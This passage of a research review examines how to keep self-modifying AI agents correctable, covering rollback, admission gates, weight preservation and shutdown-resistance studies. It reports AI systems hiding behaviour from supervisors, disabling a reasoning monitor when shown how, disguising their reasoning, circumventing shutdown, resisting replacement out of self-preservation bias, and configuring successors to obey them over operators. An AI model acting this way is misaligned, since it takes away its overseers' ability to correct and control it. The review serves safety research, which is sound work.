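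The next experiment is closer to a rollback because the update replaced the agent's policy. The agent earned points for picking ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Agents trained with the transformation accepted the update 95 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the amount of fruit, while ordinary agents accepted it about 5 percent of the time. A large bonus for accepting the update worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74 percent when fruit was scarce.

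Agents that had no way to refuse learned to avoid supervision. In the setting with the most fruit, they picked an average of 5.2 unripe fruit out of sight and 0.3 under supervision. This is perhaps the paper's most useful result for an operator, because an agent that can't veto a rollback may learn to hide the behaviour that would prompt one.

Hudson also tested the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo on 64 coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it spotted the plan. When the prompt also explained how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. With a prompt based on the transformation, this fell to 1 percent. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to 0.1 percent, though nearly all of these attempts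 had come from Kimi-K2.5. The models still cheated 92 percent of the time, and the monitor caught almost all of it. This fits the method's aim of removing the reason to block correction of a bad goal without changing the goal itself.

The fall from 73 to 1 percent may show little more than that models follow a direct instruction, because the new prompt told them to think and write as though they would disable the monitor, but told them not to actually disable it. Hudson expects training to make the behaviour more robust but hasn't tested this on language models.

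### Using the transformation with a store of versions

In a version store, the designated channel would be the official command that moves the pointer, and operators would have to use it every time. Anthropic's memory stores instead require a developer to restore an old memory by writing it over the current one. The agent may be unable to distinguish this from tampering, which the transformation gives it no reason to accept.

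The transformation seems to require giving the agent a veto over its own rollback, which few operators would want. Hudson's training method partly avoids this. When nobody sends an update, refusing and accepting lead to the same results, so a predictor can learn much of what it needs from sessions without rollbacks. But the predictor has to predict the value of a successful refusal. If it learned that refusals succeed only half the time, the direct route would be worth 7.5, and disabling the requests would again be the better choice.

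Interference must also lower the agent's score. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage actions that block updates without lowering it. If pressing the button took no time, both routes would be worth 10 + δ and the agent might take either. Deleting old versions could also benefit the agent by freeing storage for its work. If that were worth 0.1, deletion would score 10.1 + δ, and the agent would delete them without intending to avoid correction. The designers can prevent this by giving the agent no write access to old versions, or by ensuring that any attempt to delete them substantially lowers its score.

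Another problem is that every learned change in effect produces a new agent. If version 8 accepts correction but writes a version 9 that doesn't, the operators lose control at the next update. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

To construct such a goal, Hudson subtracts a penalty from the value of every action that creates an agent without this property, and then applies the transformation. The penalty must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest action values. Suppose creating an uncorrectable successor is worth 12, creating a correctable one is worth 10, and the worst available action is worth 5. The gap is 7, so a penalty of 8 reduces the uncorrectable successor to 4, below every other action. The agent can also refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates.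 The calculation therefore treats a correctable successor as though nobody will correct it, and the agent loses nothing by choosing it.

The proof assumes that the designers already know which actions create uncorrectable agents. Hudson suggests that, for now, they could approximate these actions as training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would miss many learned changes. Without any such training, an agent that lost work in a crash might write "always finish the current job before restarting" in its memory, and the note could later make it put off a rollback. The admission gate would therefore have to test whether the candidate still accepts rollback. Stored versions need the same test, since an operator could otherwise restore an old version that resists the next correction.

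### Doubts about training

The agent acts on a prediction of Q_G, which may be wrong. In the example, the agent takes the direct route because its predicted value is 10, compared with 9 for disabling the requests. If the predictor underestimates the direct route by more than 1, the agent disables the requests. A larger δ wouldn't help, because both routes receive it. The margin for error equals the penalty for interference, which is a good reason to set that penalty well above the bare minimum.

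Learning the predictions could also be dangerous, because finding out what happens when an agent refuses updates may require letting one refuse them. That is reasonable in a simulation but riskier on a company's live systems. A model that already knows a lot about the world should need fewer such trials. A predictor trained for accuracy might also steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two predictors compete to remove that incentive.

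A deeper objection is that trained models may not pursue reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded, and the model may end up with some other goal or nothing much like a goal. Hudson replies that the transformation should still help, because each action gets more reward when the agent accepts updates, and training never reinforces giving up reward to avoid them. A model without a stable goal also has less reason to resist updates. This is a good answer for behaviour that resembles the training situations, but it is less reassuring about a model that already had a long-term goal when training began and behaved well to keep that goal from being changed.

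The transformation also works through rewards, but much of the learning that versioning covers doesn't involve rewards. An agent can change its behaviour without any training by writing notes or editing its instructions. For these changes, operators can put the transformed goal in the prompt, as in the language-model experiment, but the agent might then edit the prompt.

### Ranking safety above the task

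Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach and splits the agent's goal into five separately scored parts, called heads. In order of priority, they reward the agent for:

1. waiting for a person's approval before it acts;
2. leaving the off switch as usable as it would be if the agent did nothing;
3. saying only true things;
4. avoiding actions that change what people could still achieve afterwards;
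5. doing its task.

The total score is a weighted sum, and the weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh safety. Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10 and the smallest penalty under the fourth head is 0.5. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy the conditions. Acting without approval instead of waiting loses 146 points, while it could gain at most 145 from truthfulness, caution and the task combined. It can't gain any points for leaving the off switch alone, because waiting already does that.

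Nayebi proves that the best policy in the single-step model always waits for approval when it can. Hudson's agent works without waiting for approval and accepts correction if it comes, so it needs much less human attention. Nayebi's design does more to prevent harm, because a person sees each action before the agent takes it.

Nayebi also deals with self-change directly. One measure behind the fourth head penalises the agent for altering its own values or weights, or for getting a person to alter them. The penalty is measured against what would happen if the agent did nothing, so a rollback that the operators start themselves should not be penalised. Any new agent the agent creates must inherit the same five heads.

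The guarantee for agents that act over many steps covers only those that heavily discount future rewards. Let M be the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task score, and let γ be the discount factor. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). One of these margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of M because the first three weights are larger. So γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. When the agent learns its heads imperfectly, the bound on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each added step. This agent is nearly as short-sighted as Hudson's, but it lacks the long-run prediction that compensates for short-sightedness in Hudson's.

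Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. An efficient check is possible for a fixed number of steps. An admission gate could run one on each candidate version, but it would miss a violation that first occurs after the last step checked.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have so far relied mainly on stating the behaviour they want and training models towards it. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It gives first priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of a model's "dispositions and actions". Dispositions include the tendencies a model acquires through learning, so a model that secretly steered its own training to avoid correction would violate this priority.

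Askell and Carlsmith justify the priority by arguing that training is fallible, so any version of Claude might have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. Because people need to be able to find and correct these, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning. This request is right for version 8 too, because the faulty update may have caused its confidence in its new aim.

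Under the constitution, Claude doesn't owe anyone blind obedience, even Anthropic. It may object through legitimate channels, but it may not resist by lying or sabotage. Askell and Carlsmith describe the ranking of Claude's priorities as "holistic rather than strict", meaning that safety should generally dominate but Claude still weighs the others. Nayebi's weights leave no room for such judgement, which should cope better with unforeseen situations but is harder to test. Hudson warns that corrigibility also carries a risk, because whoever controls the update channel can turn a corrigible agent towards narrow private interests.

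Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on September 14, 2026. According to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026), the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The ban on hiding reasoning matters for rollback too, because operators can't correct a fault they haven't found. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the company intends the 37-page document to guide development from 2027.

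Written rules like these don't remove an agent's reason to resist. A rule can still be useful if training makes the model care about following it, and the rule also gives operators something definite to test.

A rule about accepting rollback is also at risk if the agent can edit the file that contains it. The file-handling agent trimmed two older rules to make room for a new one, and either could have been the rollback rule. Operators can store that rule where the agent has no write access and add a rollback request to the protected cases that the gate reruns for each candidate. However, a candidate that recognised the test and cooperated only during it would still pass.

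## Whether a preserved copy changes how an agent responds to shutdown

When an operator moves the pointer from version 8 back to version 7, version 8 can stay in the store. This suggests another argument for non-destructive updates, which is that an agent has less reason to resist being replaced if replacement doesn't destroy it.

A stored copy can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent knows about the copy, trusts the operators to keep it and cares whether they do. The claim that stored versions help operators is separate, because operators can restore or study an old version whether or not any agent knows it exists.

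An agent that cares only about its goal benefits from a preserved copy only if somebody might run it again. Version 8 of the file-handling agent is meant to free disk space, and an archived version 8 frees none. Suppose the agent gains 1 unit in each period it runs, values each period at 0.99 of the one before, and expects its replacement to do nothing for its goal. Running indefinitely is then worth 100 units, and the agent would lose all of that if it were deleted. If the operators promise to restart it after ten periods, it loses only about 9.6 units. If they promise only to keep the file, and the agent estimates a 10 percent chance of a restart after ten periods, it expects to lose about 91.

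In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates one of Thornley's theorems, about an agent that can prevent the press, cause it or leave the button alone. Under six assumptions, one of which is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such, it will reliably prevent the press if it even slightly prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. Cutting the loss from 100 to 9.6 therefore still leaves the agent with a reason to interfere, though it should be willing to give up less to do so.

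In an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley adds that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. But patience also makes a promised restart more valuable. For the agent above, the promise removes about nine tenths of the loss from deletion. If that agent were less patient and valued each period at only 0.9 of the one before, it would lose 10 from deletion and 6.5 from a ten-period wait, so the promise would remove about a third of the loss.

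*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on a walk, but prefer to obey once its owner tells it to drop the thing. A request also gives an agent information, since people who urgently want it to stop may have seen a danger that it missed. An agent that responds this way doesn't need the reassurance of a stored copy. This reply works best for shutdowns that would avert a catastrophe, which are the paper's main concern. An agent asked to make way for an upgrade learns only that its operators expect the new version to do better, and it may disagree.

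Another approach is to train agents not to care how long they run. Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents in small grid games to choose at random between shorter and longer runs and to collect as many coins as they could in the time they had. Such an agent would not care about a promise of preservation either. The drawback, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is that if pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, the agent remains indifferent to the extra time no matter how many coins it could collect.

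### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, announced on November 4, 2025, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason is safety, because some Claude models in tests took harmful actions when they faced replacement by an updated version and had no other recourse. Anthropic's other reasons are that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. It calls the last reason the most speculative.

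Anthropic's main example is Claude Opus 4. In fictional scenarios, it argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left no ethical options. If the model objects mainly to a successor with different values, storing its weights doesn't remove the objection, because that successor will still take over its work.

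Anthropic can keep its promise to store models at little cost because storage takes far fewer resources than serving models to the public, which costs more roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, without committing to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for those users.

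Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat service can still talk to the model, and developers can request access. In its interviews, Opus 3 asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review the weekly essays but don't edit them, and say they have a high bar for vetoing any. Anthropic hasn't promised the same for every model.

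Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement, but this is weak evidence about the effect of storing its weights, because Anthropic also kept it in use and gave it a newsletter. Anthropic also warns that the interview setting can bias a model's answers. Neither announcement reports a comparison with a model whose weights Anthropic planned to delete.

The promise also doesn't cover much of what a learning agent acquires. An agent that a customer has run for a year may have thousands of notes in its memory, and Anthropic may keep old versions of these notes for only 30 days. The weights preserved after a retirement would not include much of what made that agent different from other copies of the same model.

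### Making policy around a model's reactions

Häggström (2025), in *On model weight preservation*, accepts several of Anthropic's reasons for preserving model weights but calls the argument from shutdown avoidance misguided. Häggström argues that if a company adopts a policy because the alternative might provoke its AI into dangerous behaviour, the company should never have built and deployed that AI. Häggström also opposes an unconditional promise to preserve weights because a company may need to destroy a hazardous model.

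This is a good rule for deciding what to deploy, but it helps a company less if it discovers the problem after release. By then, an inexpensive measure that might reduce resistance seems worth taking, provided nobody uses it to justify deploying a model they would otherwise have held back.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz (2025) argues that future models will know how companies treated earlier ones and will form expectations from that record, much as people judge someone by how they treat those who have lost power. Keeping old models may therefore encourage cooperation in many situations besides shutdown, even if models don't fear being shut down. Mowshowitz thinks the effect is modest, and there is little evidence of its size.

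Preserving models as a concession can reward threats and resistance to shutdown. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models largely avoids this because it covers models that never resisted, so no model gets a better deal by misbehaving. But Anthropic publicly cited resistance in tests as one of its reasons, and later models trained on that announcement could learn that their predecessors' resistance helped win the concession.

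### What the shutdown tests measure

The safety argument is much weaker if models resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to survival. In the test at the centre of this dispute, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time.

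Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examines a similar set-up and argues that unclear instructions caused the model to resist shutdown. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to finish the problems, which shutdown would prevent. In only 7 percent of runs, it went straight to the command that would shut it down. When they told it in advance to allow a shutdown, the rate rose to 84 percent. When they also made clear that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, it complied in all 1,000 runs.

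They then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and it still complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini. If the threat of deletion produces no resistance, a promise of preservation can't reduce it. But compliance was already at 100 percent, so the experiment could only have detected a wish to survive strong enough to override a clear order. The researchers say their results don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

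A commenter on the post objected that clear instructions hide the problem, because the model still works out that staying on helps it finish its task and, for now, gives more weight to instructions. One of the researchers replied that this kind of reasoning about a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the test gives no evidence of such a tendency. On either account, a stored copy matters fairly little here, because an archived model can't submit the missing answers.

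Newer tests also point to unfinished work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and gave the models a way to verify that each request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7 percent on the command-line tasks.

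When the models gave a reason for not complying, they mostly said that they doubted the request was genuine, that the task took priority or that they had nearly finished. Some verified the request and carried on anyway. In all three settings, they complied most readily when the request said that the task had been cancelled, which fits the idea that they were trying to complete it. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, and on the programming tasks about half the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

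The doubts about authenticity were sometimes reasonable. In a separate experiment without the verification tool, Biyani and colleagues planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. But without verification, Qwen ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on the command-line tasks. An agent that can't authenticate a rollback command may therefore resist it even if it has no wish to survive.

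Saving a copy of the work should reduce this sort of resistance more than saving a copy of the model. When an operator interrupts the file-handling agent halfway through reorganising a folder, the agent has less reason to delay if its partial results and notes will pass to the version that takes over.

### Whether a stored file counts as survival

Even if some agents care about survival, as Claude Opus 4's behaviour may suggest, they may not regard being stored as a file as survival. *Model weight preservation* (2026), an essay on the site Meditations on Digital Minds, compares stored weights to stored DNA. If someone kept your DNA and later used it to create happy people with your genes, you wouldn't expect to wake up as one of them.

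One objection to comparing weights with DNA is that weights contain much of a model's psychology, while DNA contains none of a person's memories or beliefs. The essay responds with a case in which someone in a distant galaxy happens to have exactly your genes and psychology. That person's survival still wouldn't be yours, so the existence of a perfect match doesn't seem to be enough for you to survive.

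For a model, "survival" could also mean the survival of the model in general, of the model running on one machine, or of a thread, which is the sequence of machines that handles a single conversation. Keeping one set of weights preserves the first, but it does little for a conversation that has ended or a machine that now runs something else. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies already clone models and kill them off "a billion times a day". If an agent identifies with one of those running copies, a promise to keep the weights doesn't address what it could lose.

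The essay also considers a better reply. A copied model gets its psychology from the original, while the person in the distant galaxy has no causal connection to you. If survival requires only a later being whose psychology comes from yours in this way, a copy might count. But one model can have thousands of copies, each with its own history, so a single archived file may continue the original without continuing any of the agents that split off from it.

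Learning makes this problem larger. The essay assumes that a model picks up little in conversation compared with what its weights contain. That is less true of an agent that has rewritten its instructions and built up a large memory. Preserving that agent would mean keeping its weights, instructions, memory and tools together, which a full non-destructive system would do anyway.

Whichever philosophical view is right, a promise of storage reassures an agent only if the agent believes that storage protects something it cares about. The essay warns against manipulating agents into that belief, because a capable agent might later reject it and would have good reason to see the manipulation as hostile. It still favours preserving agents because this sets a precedent for cooperation and for avoiding irreversible acts.

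The essay also suggests explaining the competing views to models and then asking what they want. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said in conversation that they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. Such answers may depend heavily on how the question is asked, but they are a reason not to assume that every model wants an exact copy kept.

Another proposal is to encourage models to think of themselves as something that survives deletion. Philosophers who hold that personal survival depends partly on what one identifies with might accept this as a real form of survival. The proposal also makes part of the question testable.

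### Teaching models what "I" refers to

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five versions of each of five open-weight models, 25 in all. They trained each version of a model to identify with a different thing: its weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences.

The training data for each self-conception consisted of 1,200 questions about identity with matching answers. Models in the weights group learned that they were one specific set of parameters and would end only when no copy of it existed. Those in the running-process group learned that they would end with the process, even if someone saved or replayed its context. Hao and Ho filtered out any answer that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement, so the data contained no instructions for a model to protect itself.

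They then asked the models to choose what to do in several scenarios. In one, an operator proposes to replace the model's parameters and delete every copy of the old ones. Hao and Ho report that models taught to identify with their weights rejected this proposal 45 percentage points more often than the base models did. But averaging their results for the five models gives a rise of only 18 points, from 53 percent to 71 percent. The 45-point figure is close to the gap between the weights group and the other four trained groups, which rejected the deletion 24 percent of the time on average.

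Models that identified with their family rejected the deletion only 5 percent of the time, and those that identified with their goal did so 11 percent of the time, both far below the base models. Teaching a model that its weights aren't what matters may therefore reduce this kind of resistance even if no one keeps a copy.

The next scenario tests whether models accept shutdown more readily when a copy remains. The operator proposes to end the model's process, delete that deployment's parameters and give its work to another deployment. The other deployment is either identical, including its memories and goal, or from a different model series. The table shows the average approval rate across the five models.

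| What the model identifies with | Identical deployment takes over | Unrelated deployment takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 11% | 5% |

Models in the weights group approved shutdown in 74 percent of cases when the same weights survived elsewhere, but in only 18 percent when the substitute was unrelated. Those in the running-process group usually refused either way, since the process would end in both cases. A surviving copy can therefore greatly change a model's choices, but only if it preserves what the model identifies with.

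The base models' results give reason not to assume that ordinary models respond this way. On average, they approved slightly less often when an identical deployment remained, but they varied widely. The base version of Gemma approved every time in both cases, while Muse approved 16 percent of the time with an identical substitute and 93 percent with an unrelated one. The base version of gpt-oss-120b usually declined to answer.

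Training models to identify with their weights could make archives more reassuring to them, but it can also make them more likely to approve extra copies of themselves that serve no purpose for the task. When asked to approve such a copy, models trained this way agreed 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the base models. An agent that accepts shutdown because it has copies elsewhere may also seek more copies, which could make it harder to control.

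Hao and Ho also asked models to configure a more capable successor, telling them that a backup of themselves would remain. The base models chose a successor that followed the operator 96 percent of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41 to 46 percent of the time. In another 43 to 48 percent of cases, they trained the successor to see itself as their continuation, and in 8 to 17 percent they chose one that would obey the old model and its backup ahead of the operator. The promise of a backup didn't stop these models from trying to shape their replacements, but it is unclear whether it made them less likely to try, because the models weren't also asked the question with no backup remaining.

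All of these results are stated choices in short hypothetical scenarios. The models had no tools and could not act on their answers. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. In the scenarios, the surviving copy was running and took over the work, unlike an archived file. By the definitions in the training data, an archived file should be enough for a model that identifies with its weights, but not for one that identifies with a goal, if no active system is pursuing that goal.

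### Replacement by a changed successor

In a version store, the new version differs from the old one, which usually sits unused. An operator who archives version 7 and replaces it with version 8 is therefore asking version 7 to accept something quite different from a handover to an identical deployment. Version 7 may treat version 8 as a continuation of itself, a rival or a threat to its goal.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a preserved copy changes how an agent responds to shutdown. The researchers showed 23 models benchmark scores for a deployed system and a better candidate, and asked whether the company should switch. Each model answered once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The researchers counted it as self-preservation bias when a model, given the same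 scores, recommended keeping the deployed system while playing that system but replacing it while playing the candidate.

Most of the models did this in more than 40 percent of 1,000 scenarios. In the role of the deployed system, they often cited integration costs that were not in the prompt, then dismissed the same costs in the role of the candidate. They may partly have been arguing for whichever role they were assigned. But in the deployed role, the most biased models also disagreed with the verdicts they gave as neutral judges.

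When the prompt added that the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one, the bias fell from 76.6 to 67.9 percent in the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B and from 33.2 to 16.7 percent in the version trained to reason at length. The second result is less certain because that model's score varied by about 15 points between runs with the same prompt. Telling the ordinary version to accept replacement reduced its bias much more, to 32.1 percent.

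Models also favoured successors from their own developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 percent, although Claude scored higher. This is mildly encouraging for version stores, since a candidate usually descends from the version it would replace. But a model might favour a related successor because it expects an easier changeover, not because it regards the successor as itself. Low resistance also isn't always a sign of good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias, yet it agreed to replacement by almost any rival, including some with worse scores.

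Migliarini and colleagues didn't vary what would happen to the old model, and no published experiment seems to have done so while replacing the model with a changed successor. A direct test would use the same successor in three conditions: the operators delete the old version, archive it, or archive it with a date for running it again. The agent would need a realistic chance to interfere, clear instructions about which order took priority, and a way to verify the operators' promise. Researchers would also have to save the agent's unfinished work in every condition, or they might mistake an attempt to finish the task for an attempt to survive.

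## Separating the proposal of a change from its adoption

An agent that is not trying to avoid correction can still propose a bad change, as the file-handling agent may have done with its path-checking rule. An admission gate is meant to catch such changes before adoption.

When the agent submits a candidate, such as version 8 of its instructions, the gate freezes it. It can do this by recording a hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the text. The gate then runs the candidate on test cases and compares the results with an earlier version's. It moves the pointer to the candidate only if the candidate passes, and rejected candidates stay in the store. The same procedure can test new weights, though those need extra checks, such as where the training data came from.

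Freezing a version matters because a test result applies only to the version tested. If the agent sees which cases version 8 failed and fixes those failures, the result is version 9. The old cases are poor evidence about version 9 because the agent wrote it to pass them.

The decision to adopt an update depends on more than test scores. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes validating an update from authorizing it (deciding who may change what the agents share) and from scoping it (choosing which users or code repositories receive it). A rule about one customer's folders might pass every test and still not belong in another customer's agent.

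### Replaying old failures and successes

The Self-Healing Harness is a working gate for rules that an agent writes for itself. Its monitoring software scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 after every turn and looks for stalls and sharp drops. When a closer check confirms a failure, the software saves the session as a test case and posts a notice. The agent can then study the session and write a rule to prevent the failure.

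The gate then replays up to three saved failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases, with the new rule available to the agent. It compares each score with the one recorded when the software saved the session. The rule passes if the score it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session, and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

Tayebati and colleagues tested four models on office-style apps, command-line work and customer service, in 16 pairs of runs, one with the Harness and one without. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Of the 383 it rejected on replay, 211 (55 percent) improved results on the failure that prompted them but damaged something that had worked. A gate that checked only for that improvement would have accepted all 211.

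This is good evidence for separate adoption because the agents were trying to improve and still often proposed rules that did damage elsewhere. The figure is rough, though. With at most two protected cases per round, the gate must have missed some damage. It may also have flagged damage that wasn't there, because agents' behavior varies from run to run and Tayebati and colleagues didn't repeat the replays to check the verdicts. The Harness also saves a session only when something in it goes wrong, so its protected cases are the parts that went well in sessions with a failure, and they leave out any job the agent has always done perfectly.

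Average task scores were higher with the Harness in all 16 pairs. Most of the gains were small, and only two of the 95 percent confidence intervals excluded zero. In the largest comparison, on 166 app tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. This consistency is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show that the gate caused the gains, because the comparison agents had no learned rules at all. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test an agent whose rules take effect immediately.

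The gate uses a weaker test for cases it can't replay. Replaying a session of the command-line tasks required rebuilding the whole environment, so the gate checked the next three sessions instead. It kept a rule if the failure stopped or its rate fell by at least 5 percentage points, and it didn't check any protected cases. If the gate has no earlier record, it treats the earlier failure rate as 100%, so a rule passes if even one of the three sessions is free of the failure. If a failure really happens in half of all sessions and the new rule does nothing, the chance of seeing it three times in a row is one in eight, so the useless rule passes seven times out of eight. On these tasks, the gate kept all 70 rules that the agents proposed.

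Even here, adoption isn't fully separate from proposal. A candidate rule is in force during its trial, so the agent can act on it before the gate accepts or rejects it. The gate only determines whether the rule lasts. If the file-handling agent wrote a rule that let it skip its safety checks, it could delete something important during the trial. When replay is possible, a designer could avoid this by testing the rule in a copy of the agent and keeping it out of live sessions until it passes.

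### How many tests are enough

Five replays can catch obvious damage but can't establish much about small effects. Hoeffding's inequality gives a standard way to work out how many tests would be enough. Suppose the gate runs version 7 and version 8 on the same n independent tasks and scores each result from 0 to 1. Each difference between the two then lies between −1 and 1. If μ is the true average gain and X̄ is the measured one,

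P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−nt²/2).

The left side is the chance that the measurement overstates the gain by t or more. Setting the right side equal to an acceptable risk α and solving for n gives

n = 2 ln(1/α)/t².

For t = 0.05 and α = 0.05, n is about 2,400. If version 8 beats version 7 by more than 0.05 on that many tasks, the operator can conclude that it is better, with at most a 5 percent risk of accepting a version that isn't. With n = 5, the margin t would have to be 1.09, which is larger than any possible difference, so even a rule that turned five complete failures into five perfect results could not be shown to be an improvement by this standard.

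An agent that keeps proposing changes also gets many chances for one to pass a test by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models while another model repeatedly edited their prompts. The usual rule keeps any edit that scores higher, and here it scored every edit on the same 40 problems. Between 30 and 42 percent of the edits it accepted brought no benefit on a larger set of new problems. When no large improvement was available, it still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run.

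A gate can allow for this by limiting the jth candidate's risk to 6α/(π²j²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the total risk stays within α however many candidates the agent proposes. The table shows how many paired tests this requires for α = 0.05.

| Candidate | Risk allowed | Tests for t = 0.05 | Tests for t = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.03 | 2,800 | 700 |
| 10th | 0.0003 | 6,500 | 1,600 |
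| 100th | 0.000003 | 10,200 | 2,500 |
| 1,000th | 0.00000003 | 13,800 | 3,500 |

The number of tests required per candidate grows slowly, by about 3,700 for every tenfold increase in j when t is 0.05, but testing all of the first thousand candidates would take about 12 million paired tests. These test counts limit only the risk of accepting a bad version. A candidate with a true gain of exactly 0.05 would reach a measured gain of 0.05 only about half the time, and the gate would need four times as many tests to accept it reliably.

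Hoeffding's inequality assumes that results vary as much as they could, so other tests often need fewer trials. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) considers a gate that makes three comparisons and must show that an update lowers the success rate on an old task by no more than 0.05. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the gate needs 4,229 pairs of trials for each comparison, even if the update changes none of the old results. If it instead counts the pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails, and finds none, 117 pairs are enough. By the same formula, the thousandth update would need 386 pairs. This method should suit small edits to an agent's instructions, which probably leave most old tasks unaffected, but it saves fewer trials when the two versions' results often differ.

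ZayxShawn's gate reduces the number of tests by stopping early. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and counts only tasks where exactly one version succeeds. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when the old one does, and accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20, for which eight wins in a row are enough. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, so the gate can check after every task. In the experiments with a real improvement hidden among useless edits, it accepted only the improvement.

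This 5 percent limit applies to each candidate separately, so a thousand useless candidates could produce up to 50 mistaken acceptances on average. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) instead limits the risk over the whole run. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The statistical version replaces each proof with a test, which is much easier to carry out but leaves some chance of error.

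### Fresh tests and a biased evaluator

Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution, set out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, builds these statistical limits into a full adoption procedure. Before testing, the operator chooses the main goals, the abilities to protect and the margins for each. The gate freezes the candidate and only then draws test tasks, so the agent can't have tuned it to them. The candidate has to meet three conditions:

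- It improves on the current version by a worthwhile margin on at least one main goal.
- It is no more than a set amount worse than a fixed reference version on any protected ability.
- It satisfies mandatory rules, such as limits on which tools it may use, that no test score can offset.

The evaluator that scores these tests may itself be wrong. A language model acting as judge might prefer the candidate's writing style, for example, and report an improvement where there is none. Lonkar therefore has the gate score a second set of tasks with both the evaluator and a more trusted procedure, such as an automatic checker or a panel of people. The gate then uses

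lower limit on the real gain = measured gain − allowance for sampling error − upper limit on the evaluator's bias.

The candidate passes a test only if this lower limit clears the margin.

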